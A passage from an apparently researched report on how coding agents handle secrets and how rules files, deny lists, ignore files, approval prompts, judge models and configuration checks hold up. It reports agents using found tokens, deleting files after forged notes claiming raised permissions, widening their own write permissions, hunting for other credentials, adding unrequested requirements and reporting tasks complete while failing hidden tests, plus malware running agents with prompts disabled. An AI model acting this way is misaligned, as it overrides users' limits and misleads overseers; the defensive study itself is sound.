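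The gate's log makes it possible to distinguish trying a forbidden action from succeeding at it. Agents tried a forbidden action in five of the 90 runs behind the gate, three without the file and two with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every attempt.

We can't tell from these numbers whether the rules file affected forbidden requests at these three boundaries, because Dhuri's run script had an error. The plan was to run the agents both with no file and with the rules file, each with and without the gate. The script ran these two conditions only behind the gate, so no forbidden action could take effect in either. It ran the neutral file only without the gate, so comparing the rules file with the neutral file changes both the file and the gate. The difference in attempts, three against two, is too small to interpret with 45 runs on each side, and an agent that receives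 a refusal from a gate may behave differently afterwards from one that meets no gate. The package test had no gate in any condition, but only one run in 45 added the package, and that was with the neutral file.

One result does suggest that a rule changed how an agent handled a secret. In the test with the powerful token, the added rule told agents never to use a credential they had not been given for the task. OpenCode used the token it found in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rule, the found token reached the service in none of five runs. In one of those runs, however, OpenCode broke the rule by sending an administrator token from a backup file to the destructive function, and the gate stopped the request.

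The script error doesn't undermine this comparison much. The gate was in front of the service in both conditions, with the rule and with no file, and it let the token through on requests not on its list. But the result comes from five runs per condition of one agent, and it is one of many secondary measures. Dhuri treats it as something to test in the next study. Claude Code and Codex CLI never used the token under any condition, so the rule had nothing to prevent.

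The file also had a harmful effect that nobody intended. One line required any operation that a caller might repeat, such as a payment, to demand a unique key from the caller so that a repeat has no further effect. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI added the key requirement to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned it, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it passed its own tests and reported the task complete but had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

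Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests, and accepts that Codex CLI's reading of the line was defensible. A better-worded line might have done no harm. Still, when someone adds a strict-sounding rule about secrets to a file that several agents share, one of them may apply it in places the writer never considered.

Dhuri's test setup accidentally left API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek in the environment of every run. In one run, OpenCode listed its environment variables and printed all four keys, which sent them to the company running its model. This leak was unrelated to the planned temptations. No agent used another company's key, and Dhuri later revoked all four.

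### Text that claims to lift a rule

A written rule is only text, so someone can write other text that claims to suspend it. Leong tested this conflict with file deletion instead of secrets. The models had a delete tool and a memory of stored notes, where Leong planted a note that falsely claimed the authority to order a clean-up.

A second version of the paper, from October 2026, withdraws the first version's main interpretation, that GPT-4.1-mini recognised the forgery in nearly every trial and deleted the files anyway. That finding came from a keyword search, which also matched statements that there was no sign of a forgery.

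The largest test covered 29 models and 50 wordings of the forged note. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, so the only protection was a request in another stored note to preserve the files. The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Counting only commands that named the protected folder gives an average of 1.2%. Adding commands that would have deleted a folder containing it raises this to 12.9%, and counting every deletion gives 20.2%. Leong fixed the first definition before collecting data and chose the second afterwards. The second is still closer to the harm that matters, because deleting the outer folder on a real disk would normally delete the protected one too.

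In another test, on 15 models, the system prompt did include a written rule, which gave the agent read-only access and forbade deletion. Models broke the rule in 132 of 7,500 trials, or 1.8%. Twelve models never broke it, while GPT-4.1-mini did so in 24% of its trials, every time with some wordings and never with others. The drop from 12.9% to 1.8% can't be attributed to the prohibition, because the forged notes and the list of models also changed. A smaller test, which used the same forged note throughout, comes closer to isolating the prohibition's effect. In that test, o4-mini deleted files in 96% of trials without the prohibition and in 40.5% with it, but Leong changed the user's request along with the system prompt.

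Leong also compared two notes of equal length under a read-only rule, after a user had asked for the deletion. None of 150 trials ended in a delete command when the note gave a practical reason for the deletion, but 53 of 150 did when it claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised. All but three of the 53 came from GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-5.5 never complied. A vulnerable model therefore followed the rule when given an argument for breaking it, but could be led to break it by a claimed exception. The model could not check whether the exception was real, because nothing in its prompt could prove where the note had come from.

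A good result in one test may not carry over to another. GPT-5.5 ignored a forged notice full of official-looking markers in every trial, but deleted files in 84% of trials when a calm request claimed no authority. In a separate experiment on changeable settings, a prohibition stopped only requests phrased in its own terms. The service behind a model's name can also vary. In one matched comparison, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one server configuration and 1 of 126 on another. Leong reached the models through an institutional gateway and could not confirm which version had answered. Many companies that buy access to a model have the same problem.

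Leong then put a check outside the model. It rejected stored notes without a valid signature and limited each deletion to a folder chosen in advance. Over 1,350 trials, the models attempted 83 deletions outside the permitted folder, and none succeeded. This confirms that the program worked as designed, but Leong doesn't claim that it would withstand a determined attacker. The check did not stop hostile instructions that arrived in a properly signed note and asked for a deletion within the permitted folder. The models carried out such deletions in 31 of 42 trials.

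### The case for written rules

Inside that folder, the only remaining protection was the model's own judgement, and a written rule is the usual way to inform that judgement. Every agent that does useful work has some area where only its judgement protects information. The online shop, for example, might let its agent read server logs and write bug reports, but want no customer details in the reports. An access check can control whether the agent may write a report, and a filter can search for the exact text of the database password, but neither can recognise every way of describing a customer's order. The shop can at least use the instruction file to tell the agent to leave customer details out.

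Many security rules seem to be of this sort. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's documented controls and found that only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The method captured about two thirds of the eligible rules, and a rule with no match in Claude Code might still have one in the operating system or at the service. Even so, a developer who replaced every written rule with built-in controls would lose most of what the rules cover. Yan is mainly concerned that developers get no feedback about which of their rules a control will enforce, so they may mistake an unenforced rule for a barrier.

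Written rules work best with an agent that would cooperate if it knew what people wanted. The assistant that read a whole environment file to get one GitLab token may have exposed the other passwords only because its instructions pointed it to the file. An instruction to fetch that one value by a safer method might have prevented ten exposures. Text in a rules file can strongly influence agents. Dhuri cites a study in which Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices, and that adding one sentence reversed most of those choices.

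Rules are also cheap. Dhuri's file added about 3 cents to a three-step Claude Code task that cost 78 cents without it. Side effects, such as Codex CLI's lost test score, are a bigger drawback, and a team can look for them by running its usual tests with and without the file. A rule's content also seems to matter more for security than for general performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that random rules improved coding agents' task performance as much as expert-curated rules did, but with Dhuri's neutral file, OpenCode still used the found token in four of five runs.

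The wording of a rule can weaken it. Anthropic recommends short files and instructions specific enough to verify. "Never use a credential you were not given for the task" is easier to check against a log than "be careful with secrets". Adding a threat may also weaken a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that stating the penalty for breaking an environmental regulation could lead a model to weigh the fine against the savings and choose the violation. Mentioning a secret also reveals to the agent that it exists. In another experiment, some models searched for credentials after a warning.

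When a rule is precise enough for a program to check, a team can keep the written rule and add an automated check. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a tool by Sharma that turns the rules in an `AGENTS.md` file into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone and 88.3% with the checks.

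## Ignore files, deny lists and approval prompts

A harness runs every tool call, so it is a convenient place for automated checks. Coding tools offer three main kinds. An ignore file lists files the agent's tools should leave alone. Allow rules name calls the harness should run without asking, and deny rules name calls it should refuse. An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user or, increasingly, to a second model.

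### The order of the checks

In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't propose a call to it. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation of 25 November 2026, every other call goes through these steps:

1. The harness runs any hooks, which are small programs the user has registered to inspect calls. A hook can block the call.
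2. The harness compares the call with the deny rules and refuses it if one matches.
3. It compares the call with the "ask" rules and prompts the user if one matches.
4. It compares the call with the allow rules and runs it if one matches.
5. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. Manual mode lets the agent read files in the project and run a built-in set of read-only shell commands, and asks the user about most other commands. In auto mode, a second model judges the call instead.

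The first match in this order decides, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

The read-only set includes `cat`, so in the online shop's project folder the agent could print `.env` without an approval prompt unless the developer had written a rule about it. Reading a password neither changes anything nor reaches outside the project, and those are the actions that prompts mainly cover.

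All five steps take place before the command starts, when the harness has only the command's text to go on.

### Naming commands and protecting files

The shop's deny rule left the shell open. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code treats the file tools and the shell as separate paths that need separate controls. A developer might try to close the shell path with deny rules that name forbidden commands. Claude Code splits compound commands into their parts and matches such a rule against the text of each part. Anthropic warns that the rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program. Many commands can show a file's contents, and the developer has to think of each one.

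A rule that names the file is a better start, because there is only one file to protect. In current versions of Claude Code, a deny rule on reading `.env` covers the built-in file tools and also common shell commands that name the file, so it does more than the simple deny rule in the shop example. But the harness still has to work out from a command's text which files it will open. It can't do this when the command searches a whole folder or when the agent writes a script that opens the file, and Anthropic says the rule covers neither case. The operating system doesn't have this problem, because every program opens files through it.

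jankovd's *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* describes one such search in a developer's project. The deny rules named the folder that held the secrets, but during a routine task Claude searched the folder above it for the names of two settings, and the results included the lines with their secret values. The developer noticed by accident, replaced both secrets and moved them to a vault, a separate service for storing secrets.

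Anthropic has gradually extended Claude Code's file rules to more kinds of file access. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has checked files redirected into a command as input, and since 2.1.290 it has also checked directory listings. Its built-in search tools follow the rules only on a best-effort basis. Each extension helps, but developers keep adding tools and scripts that the harness has never handled.

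A rule can also fail to protect the intended files because of how it is written. In a user's personal settings, a rule on `/secrets/**` protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, not the project's `secrets` folder. Claude Code also accepts a rule that forbids its search tool from searching a particular folder, but never applies it. A developer can catch mistakes like these by asking the agent to read a dummy file that the rule should block.

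### Claude Code and the `.claudeignore` file

*Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (The Register, January 2026) tested an ignore file called `.claudeignore`. Reporters put sample secrets in a `.env` file, listed that file in `.claudeignore`, and asked Claude Code (version 2.1.12) to read it, which it did. Claude Code also printed the secrets when the reporters listed `.env` in `.gitignore`, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out, but it added a warning not to publish them.

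A deny rule in the project's settings file did work. Claude Code then reported that the permission settings blocked the file and that this was expected.

Anthropic appears never to have documented `.claudeignore` as a feature. In October 2025, three months before the test, its Claude Code settings page gave deny rules as the way to exclude sensitive files. Users believed the file worked at least partly because Claude recommended it when asked how to keep a `.env` file private. Several users had reported its failure as a bug. Anthropic didn't respond to The Register's request for comment. In April 2026, the explanation on eve.gd was still a guess that nobody had implemented the file. According to Anthropic's current documentation, `.claudeignore` has no effect and users should move its entries into deny rules.

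The harness never loaded the ignore file, so the test did not show an agent defeating a barrier. An ignore file of this sort gives less protection than a written rule, because the model doesn't normally see its text either. The reporters also asked directly for the file it was meant to block, so the test did not measure how often Claude would open such a file unprompted.

### Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot

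Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a working ignore file, but what it covers has varied with the tool, version and project. In late 2025 a user reported that the agent had read and changed files outside the open folder, and asked whether hidden `.env` files were safe. A Cursor staff member replied in the forum thread *Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory* that the agent had no direct access to these files by default but could still reach them through the terminal.

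Even the first half of that answer is doubtful. In another thread, *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, staff explained that the default ignore list applied only to indexing, which prepares a project for searching, and not to the agent's file-reading tool. To block that tool, the user had to list `.env` in a file called `.cursorignore`. According to a bug report from February 2026, *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, this still did not block the agent's search tool.

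By June 2026, Cursor staff had clarified in *Documentation feedback* that its built-in tools, including search, always check `.cursorignore`, while terminal commands are subject to it only inside Cursor's sandbox. In July they added, in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, that the sandbox applies the file only if the project uses Git, because scanning an unlimited set of folders could be slow. The user who discovered this argued that the sandbox should refuse to start in projects without Git, since it showed no warning that the protection was missing. A September 2026 copy of Cursor's *Ignore files* still warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may be able to read ignored files.

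Cursor has also partly addressed the original complaint about files outside the open folder. According to its *Run Modes*, the agent can by default read, without asking, any file the user can read. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to choose a mode that asks first.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in a copy from May 2026, says that Codex CLI needs approval to go beyond its sandbox's limits, for example to use the network or edit files outside permitted folders. Actions the sandbox allows, which by default include reading files, go ahead without review. So the approval step would not stop Codex from reading the shop's `.env`, but it could stop a later attempt to send the password somewhere.

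The evidence on GitHub Copilot is weaker. AI Productivity's *Most AI Coding Tools Fail Basic File Exclusion Tests, Report Finds* summarises tests that the open-source project aiignore-cli ran on seven coding tools. It reports that only an organisation's administrators can exclude files from Copilot, and that the exclusions don't apply when Copilot works as an agent or from the command line. It also reports that Claude Code blocks access to excluded files through terminal commands, which is more than Anthropic claims for its own rules.

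Other makers acknowledge these limits. Docker warns that the ignore file for its agents governs the file tools and is not a sandbox. Cursor's security page called the modes that decide when the agent asks for approval "best-effort guardrails", according to a June 2026 copy by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

### What an approval prompt shows

An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. The prompt doesn't show which files the tests will open.

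People approve nearly all the commands they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

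An experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop checking prompts after seeing many of them. A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study but didn't tell the testers what it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

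The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or passwords at stake, so developers on real projects might take more care. The company also published the result when announcing a product meant to replace these prompts. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate would have to be much higher before approval could be the main protection for a production password.

### How stored approvals widen access

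When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. The rule matches only the command's text, so an approval for `npm test` still applies if a colleague later changes the tests to load the production password.

Some stored rules permit almost anything. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program it can write. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for Python or similar languages, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% had rules this broad; otherwise, about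 24% did. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. OpenAI advises users to save precise rules, such as one for running a project's tests, because a broad rule can remove the boundary that approval is supposed to protect.

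An approval can also change a setting the user wasn't thinking about. In the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about a pre-ticked box on the approval prompt. With the box ticked, clicking "Run" to approve one command also switched the user's general run mode to automatic review. Cursor's staff accepted that the prompt didn't make consent clear enough.

### Models that replace the prompt

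All three companies now offer a model that judges actions in the user's place. Cursor made its version the recommended default in May 2026. Anthropic did the same for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. Codex users can choose automatic review instead of manual approval.

Claude Code's judge, as Anthropic first described it, works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions, and most hostile text doesn't reach the judge. People who approve by hand don't have this protection, since the prompt includes a description of the command. The Codex judge does see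 such material, which gives it more context but also more text that could mislead it.

If Claude Code's judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user. The judge also has rules about secrets. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and the agent began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic cites this as an example of what the judge should block, because the tokens might belong to a different task.

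However, the judge does not check many ordinary reads. In Anthropic's original design, the harness automatically approves file reads and searches made with the built-in tools. By the time a judge stops the agent from posting the shop's password to a website, the harness may already have sent the password to the company that runs the model.

Adding the second stage reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With both stages, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. Because the sample of dangerous actions is small, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge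 had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

The table gives the share of dangerous actions that each judge let through.

| Judge | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Anthropic |
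| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections (running hostile code, stealing secrets, uploading data) | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each company chose its own test cases. Cursor hasn't published a comparable figure. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report only that Cursor's judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include an interruption.

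An independent test of Claude Code's auto mode had a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers wrote 128 scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised, and 81% of the risky actions went through. Anthropic had found the same weakness with ambiguous consent in its own cases. Many of the failures were edits to project files, which the harness allowed without consulting the judge, so the 81% measures the whole system rather than the judge alone. Because the scenarios were written to be ambiguous, the test can't show how often an agent would take such actions in ordinary work.

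Tests with hostile text can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the judge, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to prevent. The comparison is more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards in both companies' browser tools, and OpenAI updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

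Neither company calls its judge a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in testing where someone could mislead the judge into approving a command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice depends on careful review, and most of the 1,053 testers did not review carefully.

### A blocked connection and a new token

Approval also gives no protection when the person approving wants access that someone else has restricted. TechRadar describes a second case reported by NordLayer, the security vendor that observed an assistant repeatedly reading a file of passwords. An employee wanted an AI assistant to fetch information from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block the relevant pages. The employee asked whether a new API token would give another way in, and the assistant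 confirmed that it worked.

The employee suggested the token, so the agent did not decide on its own to get around the restriction, and this account is as unverified as NordLayer's first. The restriction applied to only one connection, and a token the employee could create still gave access to the pages. An approval prompt would probably have made no difference, because the same employee would have answered it. To close the gap, the company would have to restrict the pages in Confluence or control who can create tokens. TechRadar also recommends giving employees an approved way to get the information they need, which would remove the reason to look for another.

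The workaround could also create a new risk, because the token might be a bearer credential that stays valid long after the employee has found the page.

### The case for checks in the harness

These checks still prevent accidents, which are common in ordinary work. An agent that opens `.env` to look for a setting usually has no reason to keep trying if it is blocked. When the deny rule blocked Claude Code in The Register's test, the agent reported the block and stopped. OpenAI found that after its reviewer refused an action, Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The judge blocked the second attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

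An honest agent can also treat a refusal as a technical problem, as Gemini CLI did when it switched from its file tool to the shell. So a deny rule lowers the chance of an accidental leak, but it offers little protection against an agent that follows hostile instructions or rewrites the rule.

A deny rule on `.env` is still worth having, because it takes one line and doesn't interfere with tasks that don't need the file. It also becomes stronger if the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox. The harness then adds the paths in its deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, and the operating system applies them to sandboxed shell commands and every program those commands start.

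## Settings the agent can change itself

The sandbox strengthens the deny rule on `.env`, but the rule and the switch that turns on the sandbox are both in a settings file on the developer's laptop. The developer can edit that file, and the agent runs under the developer's account. Unless something distinguishes the agent from its user, the agent can change any setting the user can.

### Settings files, launch options and call parameters

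Most settings are stored in files. According to Anthropic, each project can have two Claude Code settings files, one that the team shares through version control and one for a single developer's preferences. A third file, in the user's home directory, applies to all of that user's projects. The user can edit all three, so any program running under the user's account normally can too. Anyone who can get a change into the repository can also edit the shared file. Claude Code applies the shared file's allow rules only after the user confirms that they trust the folder. It applies the allow rules in the developer's own project file without this confirmation, unless that file came with the repository.

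Whoever starts the agent chooses its launch options, which apply only to that session. Claude Code has one option that loads extra settings and another that skips permission prompts. The agent can't change the options its own session started with, but the operating system lets any program running under the user's account, including an agent, start a second session with different options.

The model itself sets the parameters of a tool call, because it writes the call. Claude Code's sandbox has an exit of this kind. Anthropic explains that when a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it with a parameter that asks the harness to run it outside. The permission mode determines who decides:

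- In manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed.
- In auto mode, the second model judges the command.
- In a mode that never asks, the harness refuses the retry.
- In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs outside the sandbox without anyone's decision.

An allow rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, so a developer who allowed `npm test` to avoid repeated prompts has also allowed it to run unsandboxed. The developer can prevent this with an "ask" rule on the parameter itself, which takes precedence over the allow rule and applies even in the mode that skips prompts.

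Some harnesses go further and give the agent a tool for editing its configuration.

### An agent with a configuration tool

*What May an Agent Change About Itself?* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) studies a harness that gives every agent a tool for changing its own settings, including agents with no shell or file access. The tool exists because agents worked worse when they couldn't name a setting they were missing. It changes one field at a time, without asking the user to confirm, and saves the result in a file that the harness reads at its next start.

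The study began with an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent wasn't allowed to write in the user's home directory. The agent added the home directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. The user hadn't asked for this change to the agent's permissions, which remained in place afterward.

Hossain and Mahmud distinguish fields that give the agent abilities, such as its list of enabled tools, from fields that limit where it may act, who may reach it and what checks apply to it. They let the agent change its abilities on request but protect six of the limits:

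- the directories its file tools may write to
- the people who may send it messages
- the network address where its API accepts requests
- the name of the environment variable that holds the API token, which callers use to prove who they are
- the list of commands it must not run
- the check on changes it makes after reading untrusted content

The token field holds only a variable's name, so changing it changes which value the API accepts as proof of identity without revealing the token. If the new variable held a weak or widely known value, strangers might be able to access the API.

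The configuration tool runs a fixed check before it saves a change. For five of the fields, the tool rejects every new value, even one that might narrow the agent's access, because it can't always distinguish a narrower list or address from a wider one. For the setting that controls the check on untrusted content, it rejects only the value that turns that check off. It also looks for protected fields hidden inside larger values.

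The check also applies when the owner asks in conversation. The tool receives only text, which doesn't show whether the request came from the owner or a stranger. If the tool accepted changes to the list of permitted senders, a stranger could message the agent and persuade it to add them. An owner who wants to change a limit has to edit the file directly.

### Eighteen requests, with and without the check

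The experiment used eighteen requests, each telling the agent that it could change its settings. Six direct requests named the protected change. Six indirect requests asked for an outcome that the agent could reach most easily by changing a protected field. In one of these, the owner wanted to call the agent's API from a laptop on the same wifi. The last six requests were controls that asked for legitimate changes.

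Most of the results come from what the paper calls its frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. It attempted each request six times in nearly every condition, while Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller open-weight model, attempted each request once. For every attempt, Hossain and Mahmud recorded whether the model tried to write a protected value and whether that value was in the file afterwards.

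One condition had no protection. Three had only a prohibition in the agent's instructions, which named the six fields, described the six forbidden effects, or did both. Two used the check in the tool, one with tool descriptions that omitted the check and the other with the harness's usual descriptions, which list the protected fields. The table gives the frontier model's results.

| Protection | Direct requests: values saved | Indirect requests: values saved | Attempts, both types |
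|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 25 of 72 |
| Prohibition naming the fields | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 10 of 72 |
| Prohibition naming the effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 19 of 72 |
| Prohibition naming both (half as many runs) | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 4 of 36 |
| Check in the tool, not mentioned to the agent | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 26 of 72 |
| Check in the tool, usual descriptions | 0 of 36 | 0 of 35 | 25 of 71 |

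Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases (35%). It changed the network address most often, in 10 of the 12 cases that targeted it. Five of those changes came from the wifi request, which contained no mention of an address. Llama saved a protected value in 7 of 12 cases.

Of the two shorter prohibitions, the one that named the fields stopped every direct request, but the model still saved values on 10 of 36 indirect requests. With no prohibition it saved them on 8 of 36, a difference that chance easily explains. The prohibition that named the effects stopped every indirect request but did not measurably change the results for direct ones. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model compared the prohibition with the words of the request rather than with the effect of its own action. For example, when a request asked the agent to use the token variable that a secrets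 manager supplies, the model changed the token field in all six attempts, even though the prohibition named that field.

Combining the two texts worked better, with 4 values saved in 36 cases compared with 12 in the same run without either text. A team that can change only the prompt should therefore name both the settings and the effects it wants to forbid, but it should still expect failures.

There were only six requests of each type, and six attempts at the same request are far from independent, so Hossain and Mahmud put the effective sample size closer to six than to 36. The finding that the two prohibitions failed in opposite ways is still fairly convincing, because the differences were large and appeared in both runs. Other models, or the same model with reasoning turned on, might be more reliable at matching a request to a prohibition worded differently.

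The check didn't noticeably interfere with legitimate changes. With it, the frontier model completed 22 of 35 control requests in one condition and 20 of 32 in the other, compared with 21 of 36 without protection. All three rates were low because the model often misunderstood the configuration format.

### Attempts and outcomes

Across both models, the check let through no protected writes in 167 cases. As with the proxy in Uppala's test, this result follows from the code and is little evidence of how the models behave. The models tried to make a protected change in 65 of the cases, so the check did have changes to block.

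Outcomes alone don't show whether an agent never tries a forbidden action or tries often and is always blocked. The difference matters as soon as someone removes the check or gives the agent a way around it. The frontier model tried to change its own limits in 36% of cases with the check and 35% without it, so the check stopped the changes from taking effect but didn't make the model less inclined to attempt them.

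Hossain and Mahmud found an example of the problem in their own harness, which includes a safety test of six web pages containing hostile instructions. In three runs on two models, no forbidden action took effect, but the agents never attempted one, so the gate meant to block such actions was not tested. The result would have been the same with a broken gate, so it is not evidence that the gate works.

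The same reasoning applies to secrets. If a company reports that its agent never sent a password to an outside address, it should also report how often the agent tried. A blocked attempt can be a sign of a misleading instruction or a missing permission, even when the barrier holds.

In most of the attempts in this experiment, the agent did what the user asked by the shortest route. Every indirect write that Hossain and Mahmud observed carried out the user's literal request. In pilot runs, where the requests didn't give permission to change settings, the frontier model left its settings alone, following the tool description's instruction not to configure anything on its own initiative. The incident with the home directory didn't recur in 24 attempts at a similar request. The 35% rate therefore applies to users who have told the agent it may change its settings, and it would probably be much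 lower for users who haven't.

An agent can cause harm even when it only does what it is asked. The owner who wanted to use the API from a laptop had agreed to settings changes, but probably hadn't thought about opening the API to every machine on the network. If the tool had shown that specific change to a person for approval, they could have objected.

### What a shell does to the check

Hossain and Mahmud also looked for ways around their check. They put seventeen changes through the tool directly, without a model, and the tool rejected nine and saved eight. Of those eight, only enabling or permitting a shell gave the agent a way to widen its limits. They then wrote seventeen new requests designed to find gaps, including some where the user insisted after the agent refused. Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it tried to save one in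 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded.

The agent could still bypass the protection through a shell, which can write to the configuration file directly. Enabling a shell counts as an ability, so the agent may do it on request, and from the next start the agent can change the six protected fields.

Hossain and Mahmud's rule is to treat any ability that lets the agent change a limit as a limit itself. The released check doesn't apply this rule to the shell. Until it does, they advise either withholding the shell or applying the same check when the harness loads the file. Nobody has built the second option yet, and it may be difficult. If the owner and the agent's shell both write to the file under the same account, its contents don't show who made a change. The harness would need a separate record of the owner's limits, stored where the agent can't write.

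Stored rules can also change without the agent editing them. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that an outside service allowed to answer Claude Code's permission requests could alter the user's stored rules, but not those set by an administrator.

### The Nx theft and the launch option

In the Nx theft of August 2025, malicious software started agents with their permission prompts switched off. Developers use Nx to build and test software, and it is installed about six million times a week. According to *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, attackers stole the project's publishing token and used it to skip the normal release process and publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours.

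The malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It collected environment variables and access tokens itself, then looked for three command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with the option that skips permission prompts and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets. It then created public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts and uploaded what it had collected.

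As Docker points out, the malware itself chose the launch option that turned off permission prompts, and the agents already had the developer's access to files. Anyone who can start an agent can turn off its prompts this way. Even if a developer had approved every command by hand for months, those choices applied only to the developer's own sessions, and the malware started a new one.

The 2,349 stolen credentials in Ganesan's summary match the count in GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), which found that about half still worked. The figure of 1,079 machines is less certain, because GitGuardian's analysis counted repositories with at least one secret, although its summary says "developer systems". The number of machines could be lower, since some victims had several repositories, or higher, since GitGuardian didn't see every case. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* puts the number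 of users with leaked secrets above 1,700.

The agents contributed little to this total. Wiz examined over 20,000 files that the attackers had taken with the agents' help and found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in them. The malware had collected most of the credentials directly. GitGuardian reports that the malware tried to use an agent on 366 systems and got the requested list from only 95 of them.

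Several things got in the attackers' way:

- Many victims had no agent installed, or one that wasn't properly set up. GitGuardian found at least one agent on a third of affected systems, and Wiz puts the share at about half.
- Claude refused the task in almost a quarter of its sessions. Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini CLI's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its sessions, even with permission prompts switched off.
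- Some copies of Claude Code required the user's approval before they would accept the option that skips prompts.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

None of these was a dependable barrier. The attackers rewrote their request during the attack, and Wiz traces some refusals to a version that claimed to be an authorised security test. Attackers who can try several versions can keep the one that models refuse least often. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that Gemini CLI's folder restriction is also a changeable setting when the agent has a shell. It stopped sessions here because the agent didn't use the shell to get around it.

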